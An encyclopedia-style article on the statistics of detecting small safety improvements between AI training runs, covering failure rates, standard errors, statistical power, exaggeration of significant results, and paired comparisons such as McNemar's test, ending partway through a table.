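# Statistical evaluation of small safety improvements across AI training runs

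## Safety scores, training runs and significance tests

Statistical evaluation of small safety improvements means using statistics to judge whether one version of an AI model behaves more safely than another when the two differ only slightly. Developers train a language model, test it, change something and train it again, and each version may be slightly safer or less safe than the last. Test scores also vary for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a different choice of test questions, randomness in the model's answers to the same question, or labelling mistakes. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a difference of a fraction of a percentage point between two versions is real. Small real changes still matter because they add up over many versions, in either direction.

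A training run is one execution of a training procedure. It produces one final set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or at the end of a run. A run's data, objectives and settings make up its training recipe. Every recipe leaves some choices to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models.

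### How a safety score is made

The developer gives the model a set of prompts, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A judge, which is a language model or a classifier, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The score is the average of the labels, and the failure rate is the share of test prompts that get an unsafe answer. Language models pick each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

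Developers usually publish a success rate rather than a failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, reports the share of answers that language models graded as not unsafe under the company's policies. Anthropic publishes a "harmless response rate", which its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 put at 98.76%, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Expressed as a failure rate, the change is from 2.73% to 1.24%, which makes it easier to see that failures fell by more than half.

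A safety score depends on choices at every step. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, because the vast majority of usage is at those settings. Policies, judges and prompt sets change too, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores from outside its table are generally not comparable with those inside it. A fair comparison of two models needs the same prompts, settings and judge.

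### Why the remaining gains are small

Leading models already refuse most plainly harmful test requests. By August 2025, OpenAI described its recent models as close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests and wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". Such a test is usually called saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores near the top and has little room to improve. A model that fails on 1% of prompts can gain at most one percentage point.

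OpenAI responded with a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which draws on difficult conversations from real use. Its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both give saturation of the older tests as the reason. Tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, have also become saturated. On one such test, which plants the instructions in the output of connected services, OpenAI listed scores of 0.649 for GPT-5.1 and 1.000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has since retired that test and a companion one because they were saturated.

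Harder prompts leave room for improvement, but small differences in scores are still hard to interpret. On the extremism category of the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI reports scores of 1.000 for GPT-5.4, 0.925 for GPT-5.5 and 0.962 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. Judging by the rounding, the category has about 53 conversations, and the models gave 53, 49 and 51 safe answers. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol gave two more safe answers than GPT-5.5.

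Failures are also rare in ordinary traffic, regardless of results on the hard sets. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Small changes at rates like these occur in both directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests than for Claude Opus 5, a difference due mainly to requests about illegal substances.

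### One pair of models, then ten runs

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 2,000 harmful-request prompts. The old model fails on 20 (1.0%) and the new model fails on 16 (0.8%). Suppose also that these are the true rates, meaning the rates the models would show over an unlimited supply of such prompts. A real developer sees only the counts, but assuming the true rates makes it possible to check whether a statistical method detects an improvement known to be real.

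The new model failed four fewer times in 2,000, which is a small absolute difference but a one-fifth reduction in failures. Over a million requests of this kind, that would mean 8,000 harmful answers instead of 10,000.

If ten successive training runs each cut the failure rate by a fifth, starting with the drop from 1.0% to 0.8%, the rate after *k* runs is 1.0% × 0.8^*k*.

| Runs completed | True failure rate | Expected failures on 2,000 prompts |
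| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.80% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.64% | 12.8 |
| 5 | 0.33% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 2.1 |

The ten runs together remove almost nine-tenths of the failures, a reduction any developer would want to know about. But each improvement is harder to detect than the last, because each run cuts an already smaller failure rate by a fifth. The first run lowers the expected number of failures on the test by four, and the tenth lowers it by about half of one.

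### What a significance test does

How far would the old model's count move if nothing about the model changed? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, approaches the question by treating the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of prompts. The score on the test is then an estimate of the score on that population, and the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated measurements. For labels that are either safe or unsafe, the formula is

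SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of prompts. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points; for the new model it is 0.20. In failures rather than percentages, the old model's count would typically land four or five away from 20 on a fresh set of 2,000 prompts. That is as large as the improvement the developer is looking for.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. It comes from a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Miller takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.56% to 1.44% for the old model and 0.41% to 1.19% for the new one. (With so few failures this simple recipe is only rough, and better intervals exist.)

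A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference between the two models. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In the example, the two models failed 36 times between them. If they were equally safe, each failure would be about as likely to belong to one model as to the other, like the toss of a coin. A split of 20 to 16, or a more lopsided one in either direction, occurs in about 62% of sets of 36 tosses, so the p-value is about 0.62. A quicker approximation, based on the difference divided by its standard error, gives about 0.50. Both figures are far above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant. A p-value of 0.62 does not mean that the models have a 62% probability of being equally safe, because the calculation assumes that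 they are equally safe and so cannot give the probability of that assumption.

A significance test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or Type I error, is a significant result when there is no difference, and the 0.05 threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A miss, or Type II error, is a non-significant result when there is a real difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. The example assumes that the new model is safer, so the non-significant result is a miss. With 2,000 prompts and rates this low, power is far below 80% and misses are the normal outcome.

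OpenAI uses such tests in its system cards. For the simulated ChatGPT traffic, it applied Fisher's exact test, which rests on the same reasoning as the coin tosses, with a threshold of 0.1. Only two changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol were significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once. Either result could be a false alarm, since a threshold of 0.1 allows up to one, on average, for every ten categories in which nothing has changed.

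Non-significant results need as much care. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI attributed several small declines to "natural noise" because they were not statistically significant. The test alone does not justify that conclusion, since a non-significant decline may be noise or a real decline that the test missed, and the p-value alone cannot show which. OpenAI worded the GPT-6 Astra card more safely, describing a lower score on hateful image prompts only as not statistically significant.

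### Three claims that one score can be asked to support

When a developer says that the new model is safer, the sentence can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What could have come out differently by chance | What reduces the uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This checkpoint is safer on these prompts | The sampled answers | More answers to each prompt |
| This checkpoint is safer on prompts of this kind | The sampled answers and the choice of prompts | More prompts as well |
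| The new recipe produces safer models | The answers, the prompts and the seed of each run | More training runs as well |

Mistakes by the judge can distort the evidence for all three.

The narrowest claim is about these prompts only, and sometimes that is all a developer needs. If the 2,000 prompts are attacks that worked in the past, the developer may only want to know whether they still work. Because the prompts are fixed, the developer doesn't have to account for how results would vary with a different sample of prompts, and enough repeated answers can remove almost all uncertainty about whether these attacks still work.

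The claim that the checkpoint is safer on prompts of this kind extends to prompts nobody has tried. The standard error above accounts for this only if the test prompts are independent draws from the population in question, and in safety test sets they often are not. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI used attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected. A test made from earlier models' weak points favours a new model, and the standard error does not correct for that. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers an Anthropic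 paper of November 2026 which argues that refusal rates on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Even a very precise result on 2,000 single requests would not settle how the model behaves in longer conversations.

A claim about the recipe has to account for variation between random seeds. If the developer had run the old recipe again with another seed, the resulting model might have failed on 0.8% of prompts, and a second run of the new recipe might have produced a model that failed on 1.0%. One run of each recipe is not enough to tell how likely that is. Testing the two checkpoints on two million prompts instead of 2,000 would measure their failure rates very precisely but would not reduce this uncertainty.

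Which claim matters depends on the decision. A developer about to release a particular checkpoint needs to know how that checkpoint behaves, not how other runs of the same recipe would have behaved, while a developer choosing the recipe for the next ten runs needs the claim about the recipe. The two claims are easy to confuse. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported statistically significant improvements over GPT-4o on requests for illicit help and attributed them to safe-completions, a training method that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on whether to refuse the request. The significance test cannot support that attribution by itself, because it compares two released models that differ in many other ways. OpenAI also cites controlled internal experiments, which are better evidence for a claim about how to train.

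## Why a significance test misses a small improvement

The test comparing 20 failures with 16 missed a real improvement because the sample was too small. A test's power depends on the size of the true difference relative to the standard error of the measured difference, and with 2,000 prompts the standard error is larger than the true difference.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

Suppose the developer tests each model on its own random set of *n* prompts. The measured difference is the old model's failure rate minus the new model's, and chance errors in both rates contribute to it. Miller combines them by adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the root. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ this gives

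SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

If two models have true rates of 1.0% and 0.8% and each is tested on 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.30 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 0.20 points.

At the 5% level, a measured difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference also varies around the true one. In 80% of repeated tests it lands higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. So for 80% power the true difference, *δ*, has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *δ* equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

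n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

For the example, that is 7.85 × 0.01784/0.002², or about 35,000 prompts for each model.

The same reasoning gives the power of the smaller test. With 2,000 prompts, the true difference is only 0.67 standard errors, so the measured difference must exceed it by at least 1.29 standard errors to reach significance. This happens by chance in just under 10% of tests. Including the rare tests that are significant in the wrong direction, the power is just over 10%.

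Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, because *δ* is squared in the formula. In the table, the old model's failure rate is fixed at 1.0% and the new model's varies. The figures are approximate, especially where few failures are expected.

| New model's true failure rate | Prompts per model for 80% power | Power with 2,000 prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 2,100 | 79% |
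| 0.5% | 4,700 | 45% |
| 0.8% | 35,000 | 10% |
| 0.9% | 148,000 | 6% |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With 2,000 prompts and a starting failure rate of 1.0%, it is about 0.7 percentage points, so the new model would have to fail on only 0.3% of prompts. Reaching that rate takes between five and six runs in the ten-run example.

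It would take about 263,000 prompts per model to detect, with 80% power, the tenth run's drop in failure rate from about 0.13% to 0.11%. Each time the failure rate halves, detecting the same proportional improvement takes roughly twice as many prompts.

Relaxing the significance threshold raises power only a little. With the 0.1 threshold that OpenAI applied to its simulated traffic, power on 2,000 prompts would rise from 10% to less than 18%, and the false-alarm rate would double. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, depending on how often both models fail on the same prompt.

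### Power in published evaluations

Researchers in natural language processing had this problem before safety tests of chatbots were common. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. One of its tasks, SST-2, has 1,821 test items, close to the 2,000 in the example, and the best model at the time got 97.2% of them right. A new model would have needed to be about 1.02 points better for a test to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points over the models used for comparison.

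On the larger GLUE tasks, the average claimed gain was bigger than the minimum detectable effect, but Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of all the claims of improvement they collected. Their calculations already assumed that both models had answered the same items, so pairing alone was not enough to fix the low power.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight published safety test sets to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 questions). AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely cited sets of harmful requests, had 22.6% and 18.7% power. These percentages match a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. A two-sided test would have less power. Kaur calculated that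 a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power, the same number the formula above gives.

Kaur assumed the 1% harm rate rather than measuring it on each test set. The sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The audit is therefore about sample sizes, not the quality of the prompts. It also concerns a much bigger improvement than the one in the example. For a cut of one-fifth, a test of AdvBench's size would have roughly 6% power, barely above the 5% expected by chance if the models were equally safe.

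A test set that is too small for comparing two models can still be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur points out that a model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers on 299 prompts. A model that gives none is therefore fair evidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 1%. Comparing two models is harder because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is smaller than either rate.

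Outsiders often cannot check the power of a published comparison. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation methods published between 1981 and 2024. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 was classified as addressing the parameters of statistical tests, a category that includes power and sample size. Publication rules do little to change this. The review also examines the author checklists for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics, and finds that both cover the reliability of statistical tests but neither has an item on power. The review covers only a selection of papers, and at least one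 paper from that period, Miller's of November 2024, devotes a section to power.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

With a power of 10%, a developer should expect a non-significant result whether or not the model has improved. Tests give one 95% of the time if nothing has changed, and 90% of the time if the failure rate has fallen by a fifth. A non-significant result therefore gives almost no reason to favour one possibility over the other.

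The same problem is visible in the confidence interval for the difference in failure rates. The measured improvement in the example is 0.20 points, but the 95% interval runs from a worsening of about 0.39 points to an improvement of about 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with the failure rate having risen by more than a third or fallen by more than three-quarters. The interval also includes no change, but the data give no particular reason to choose that value.

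Missing a small change matters most when the change is for the worse. If a training run raises the failure rate from 0.8% to 1.0%, a significance test on 2,000 prompts will miss the increase nine times out of ten. A developer that releases every new version unless the test shows it is significantly less safe will therefore release most versions with an increase of this size. Showing that a model is no worse requires a different test, for which the developer chooses the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate beforehand.

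Claims of "no change" are also common outside safety testing. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and then report that its accuracy has not dropped. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out a rule for auditing such reports. The auditor calculates how many test items a study would have needed to show that accuracy stayed within two percentage points, or within whatever margin the claim states. If the study used fewer, the auditor labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", meaning that the study was too small to support the claim, which may still be true.

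The same rule would work for safety scores, but the margin would have to be much smaller. A model's failure rate could triple from 1% to 3% of prompts and still stay within a two-point margin.

A verdict of "significant" or "not significant" also leaves out the size of the change. Training can change a failure rate by any amount, but the verdict has only two possible values. On 2,000 prompts, 24 failures against 12 is significant (p = 0.04 by the quick approximation), while 23 against 12 is not (p = 0.06). One answer out of 4,000 changes the verdict, though the evidence is nearly the same.

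The same measured improvement can also be significant in one evaluation and not in another. With measured rates of 1.0% and 0.8%, that approximation gives p = 0.50 for 2,000 prompts per model and p = 0.005 for 35,000. The estimated improvement is 0.2 percentage points both times, and only the precision differs. A reader who sees only whether each result was significant might conclude that there was an improvement in the second case but not in the first.

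### Why significant improvements look too large

Even the one test in ten that reaches significance exaggerates the improvement. With a standard error of 0.30 points, a measured difference has to be nearly 0.6 points to be significant, which is almost three times the true difference of 0.2 points. The developer would need to see something like 24 failures against 12, which looks as if the failure rate has halved when it has really fallen by a fifth.

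Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both follow from the true effect *D* and the standard error *s*. For estimates that follow a normal distribution,

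Power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

Type S error rate = Φ(−1.96 − D/s)/Power

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The exaggeration ratio comes from simulating many estimates and averaging the significant ones.

Here *D*/*s* is 0.67, the exaggeration ratio is about 3.6, and the Type S error rate is about 4%. If 1,000 developers each made this same improvement and tested it on 2,000 prompts per model, about 103 would get a significant result. Roughly 99 of them would report an improvement, averaging about 0.7 points, and about four would report that the new model was less safe.

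The distortion depends heavily on power. If the new model's true failure rate were 0.5%, significant results would overstate the improvement by a factor of about 1.5 and would almost never have the wrong sign. If the rate were 0.9%, they would overstate it by a factor of about seven, and 18% of them would have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

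Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research on sex ratios at birth made even a one-point difference implausible. If the true difference had been one point, 19% of significant results from a survey of that size would have had the wrong sign, and the average significant result would have been about eight times too large.

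Low power has similar effects in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the power of the median clinical trial at about 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. According to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), confidence intervals around significant results also contain the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. In the safety example, a 95% interval around a significant result would contain the true difference only about 72% of the time.

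An exaggerated estimate can also hide the weakness of the test that produced it. Suppose a developer gets a significant improvement of 0.7 points and enters it in the sample-size formula. The formula gives about 2,100 prompts, so the original 2,000 look sufficient. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect should come from outside the data. A developer could base it on similar earlier runs, as long as it includes the runs that showed no significant improvement. If it counts only the significant ones, the assumed effect will also be too large, and so will any running total of the gains.

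*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues for limiting these measures to teaching and to discussing studies that did not follow good practice. It argues for alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest measured difference that would count as significant. This is nearly 0.6 points in the example, and it can be calculated without guessing the true improvement. A wrong sign is also rarer than the 4% Type S error rate may suggest, because that rate covers only significant results. Among all tests of this improvement, about four in a thousand are significant in the wrong direction. But a reader who sees only the significant results needs the 4% figure, and the critical effect size does not show how far the reported gain is likely to exceed the true one.

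### When trivial differences become significant

Very large tests have the opposite problem. Two different sets of weights will almost never have exactly the same failure rate, so the null hypothesis of no difference is nearly always false. With enough prompts, a significance test will reject it however small the difference is. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this objection in 1967, and Jacob Cohen made it again in 1994. Both were writing about psychology, where almost any two variables are at least slightly related.

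Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1.00% and 0.99% with 80% power would take about 15 million prompts per model. No hand-written safety test is close to that size, but a developer could reach it by automatically labeling logs of ordinary use. Low power is the more pressing problem for most safety comparisons.

A tiny difference can also be important. Across a billion requests of the same kind, a fall of 0.01 percentage points would mean 100,000 fewer harmful answers. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each answer does and on the drawbacks of the change, and a p-value measures neither.

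*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect, the smallest change that would matter, instead of against zero. A significant result then shows that the improvement is larger than that minimum, so a trivial difference cannot pass just because the sample was huge. This requires a larger sample. To show that the improvement in the example exceeds 0.1 points, the developer would need about 140,000 prompts per model instead of 35,000, because the true improvement is only 0.1 points above that minimum.

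### The dispute over significance testing

Problems like these led the American Statistical Association to publish Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* in 2016. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles. One is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Another is that scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

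In 2019, an editorial in one of the association's journals went further and recommended dropping both "p < 0.05" and the phrase "statistically significant", as *Invitation to discuss the ASA Task Force on Statistical Significance and Replication* (2021) recounts. The association's president, Karen Kafadar, worried that readers would take this for official policy, so she convened a task force chaired by Linda Young and Xuming He. Its statement, with Yoav Benjamini as first author, appeared in 2021. Megan Higgs, in *Thoughts on “The American Statistical Association President’s Task Force Statement”* (2021), quotes its central claim that p-values and significance tests, "properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that should not be abandoned". The statement also describes thresholds as helpful when someone has to act, as a reader pointed out in a mailing-list thread started by Schwartz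 (2021).

The best argument for keeping some kind of threshold in safety work is that developers have to decide which changes to adopt. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to its training recipe and none of them affects safety. It would adopt nearly half of them if it accepted every change that happened to score better, but only two or three if it required a significant improvement at the 5% level. The test limits the number of useless changes adopted even when power is low, although it then also rejects most of the changes that would have helped.

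Defenders also dispute that tests cause exaggeration. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes it to paying attention only to significant results, which is true but incomplete. If all 1,000 developers in the earlier example published their results, significant or not, the average measured improvement would be close to the true 0.2 points. But people usually use the significance threshold to select results, so a culture that rewards significance will produce exaggerated estimates.

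The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who welcomed the task force in *Statisticians Rise Up To Defend (error statistical) Hypothesis Testing* (2021), bases her defence of testing on what she calls severity. Data support a claim only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. By this standard, a non-significant result on 2,000 prompts gives no good support to the claim that nothing changed, because the test would probably have come out non-significant even if the failure rate had fallen by a fifth. Concluding that nothing changed is the most common misreading of a non-significant result.

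Severity also limits what a significant result supports. If the old model fails 24 times and the new one 12 times, the result is good evidence that the new model is safer, because two equally safe models would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 2% of the time. But it is weak evidence that the failure rate fell by at least 0.6 percentage points, because about half of all tests would show a drop that large even if the true drop were slightly smaller.

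Gelman rejects the framework more completely. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), a reply to questions from Mayo, he calls statistical significance a bad way to summarise data. He says he would not typically use the Type S and Type M tools himself, because they also depend on a significance threshold, but he recommends them to others as an improvement on power and Type I and Type II errors.

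The two sides partly agree about the safety example. Neither would accept "not significant" as proof that the models are equally safe, and neither would take a significant drop of 0.6 points at face value. Dropping the word "significant" would not make 2,000 prompts more informative, and the developer would still have to decide whether a miss or a false alarm is worse. The usual convention of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power allows a miss rate four times the false-alarm rate. With 2,000 prompts, it is about eighteen times. A developer might accept that ratio when choosing between two minor changes to a training recipe, but it is much harder to defend when a miss means failing to detect that a model has become less safe.

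## Noise from test questions and sampled answers

The old model's standard error of 0.22 percentage points reflects randomness in both the choice of prompts and the model's answers. Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces only the noise from the answers, while testing both models on the same prompts reduces the noise from the choice of prompts.

### Splitting the variance of a score

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. The standard error of a score is the square root of the variance of a single label divided by the number of prompts. Suppose that each prompt has its own failure probability, *x*, which is the share of unsafe answers the model would give if someone sent it that prompt over and over. Miller uses the law of total variance to split the variance of a label, *s*, into two parts:

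Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

where E means the average over prompts. Var(*x*) is the question variance, which measures how much the failure probability differs from prompt to prompt. E[σ²] is the answer variance, the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise.

For labels that are either safe or unsafe, σ² is *x*(1 − *x*). If *p* is the average of *x*, the question variance is E[*x*²] − *p*² and the answer variance is *p* − E[*x*²]. Their sum is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance in the earlier standard-error formula. This total depends only on the overall failure rate *p*, so a test with one answer per prompt can't show how much of its noise comes from each part.

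If the developer averages *K* answers to each prompt, the answer variance falls to E[σ²]/*K* and the question variance stays the same. The benefit depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. The table shows three imaginary models, each tested on 2,000 prompts, that fail 1% of the time on average.

| How the failures are spread | Share of variance from answers | Standard error, one answer per prompt | Standard error, ten answers per prompt |
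| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 0% | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |
| 2% of prompts fail half the time | 51% | 0.22 points | 0.16 points |
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 100% | 0.22 points | 0.07 points |

The first few repeated answers to each question reduce the variance most. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

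To estimate the split, the developer needs at least two answers to each question. Wang warns that the spread of the per-question averages overstates the question variance, because some answer noise remains in each average. Wang's correction subtracts that noise. Without it, estimates from five answers per question on a mathematics test were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

Another common method is to run the whole test several times and report how much the total score varies. This measures only the answer variance, because every run uses the same prompts. For this reason, Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents. The method also wastes information: in Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, an estimate from the spread of the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one that used the answers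 to each question separately.

The question variance matters only for claims that go beyond the 2,000 prompts tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on a wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy", according to Executive Gov's summary.

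Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text, can remove the answer variance, but Miller advises against it unless the developer wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely option. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the model then gets each true-or-false question either always right or always wrong, which triples the question variance. Temperature zero can also shift the average. If the probabilities run from one-third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. In a safety test, a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in ten at the normal setting might get none at temperature zero, although users would still see the harmful answers.

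### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much safety labels vary between answers to the same request. The study used 876 direct harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds fix the random choices made while answering, not those made in training. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

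Part of that figure comes from the design. With the temperature held fixed, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label across the five seeds at temperature zero, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The answers vary a little even at zero, probably because of rounding in the hardware. Using three labels also raised the average share of changing prompts, which was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as unsafe, and 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe. Some changes came from the judge. For one model at temperature zero, it gave different labels to five identical answers on at least 9 of the 81 changing prompts.

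The share of prompts whose label changes between answers also rises with the number of answers, so it is a poor measure of risk by itself. If a model had a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, the label would change on about 18% of prompts over 20 answers per prompt, though the model would fail no more often than one that always fails on the same 1% of prompts.

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, single answers matched the majority label from all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. That advice applies to deciding how a model usually responds to a particular prompt. Single answers are enough to estimate a failure rate without bias, because it is an average over prompts, and those that happen to look worse than usual tend to be offset by others that look better. Majority labels can distort that average, because a prompt that gets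 a harmful answer 8 times out of 20 is counted as safe even though its failure rate is 40%.

Larsen acknowledges that the largest models may behave differently. The changes were concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related by keyword, the majority label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. This was true of none of the 15 self-harm requests. Repeated answers are therefore more useful to a developer on some parts of a test set than on others.

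### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A paired comparison gives both models the same prompts and analyses the difference prompt by prompt. Let *A* and *B* be the labels of the old and new models on one prompt, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let μ_A and μ_B be their averages. The distance of *A* − *B* from its own average is (A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B). Its square is

(A − μ_A)² + (B − μ_B)² − 2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)

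and averaging over prompts gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. It is zero when each model gets a separate random set of prompts, which gives the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference. If the models share prompts, a hard prompt raises both failure counts, so much of its effect cancels when the developer subtracts one count from the other.

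Suppose that the 20 failures of the old model and the 16 of the new one overlap like this:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model safe | 1,974 | 6 |
| Old model unsafe | 10 | 10 |

The new model passed ten prompts that the old model had failed and failed six that it had passed. Both models failed another ten, so the covariance is 10/2,000 − 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.00492. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances, 0.01784, leaves 0.0080, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.30 to 0.20 percentage points. If this overlap is typical, the developer needs about 15,700 prompts for 80% power instead of 35,000.

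If the new model had fixed four prompts and broken none, the standard error would be only 0.10 points, and about 4,000 prompts would be enough. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the standard error depends on how many prompts change label, because with differences this small the variance is almost exactly the share of prompts that change.

Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. The random parts of their answers are unrelated, so the covariance comes entirely from how their failure probabilities vary together across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1% chance of failure, pairing would not help.

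Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 0.22 points, which corresponds to the two models' results differing on about 20 of the 2,000 prompts. But all of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so a developer should check whether the same holds for rare safety failures.

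Readers can't make this calculation if developers publish only total scores. If two developers report 1.0% and 0.8% on the same test, an outsider can't tell whether their models' results differ on four prompts or 36. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is a significance test for paired labels with two possible values. It uses only the prompts where the two models' labels differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the two kinds of change "fixes" and "breaks". The exact version of the test applies the earlier coin-toss calculation to these changes, since fixes and breaks would be equally likely if the models were equally safe.

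With ten fixes and six breaks, p is about 0.45. With four fixes and no breaks, p is the probability that all four tosses land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Five fixes and no breaks give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so six changes in one direction are the fewest that can reach the 0.05 level.

Each break raises the requirement:

| Prompts broken | Fewest fixes for p below 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
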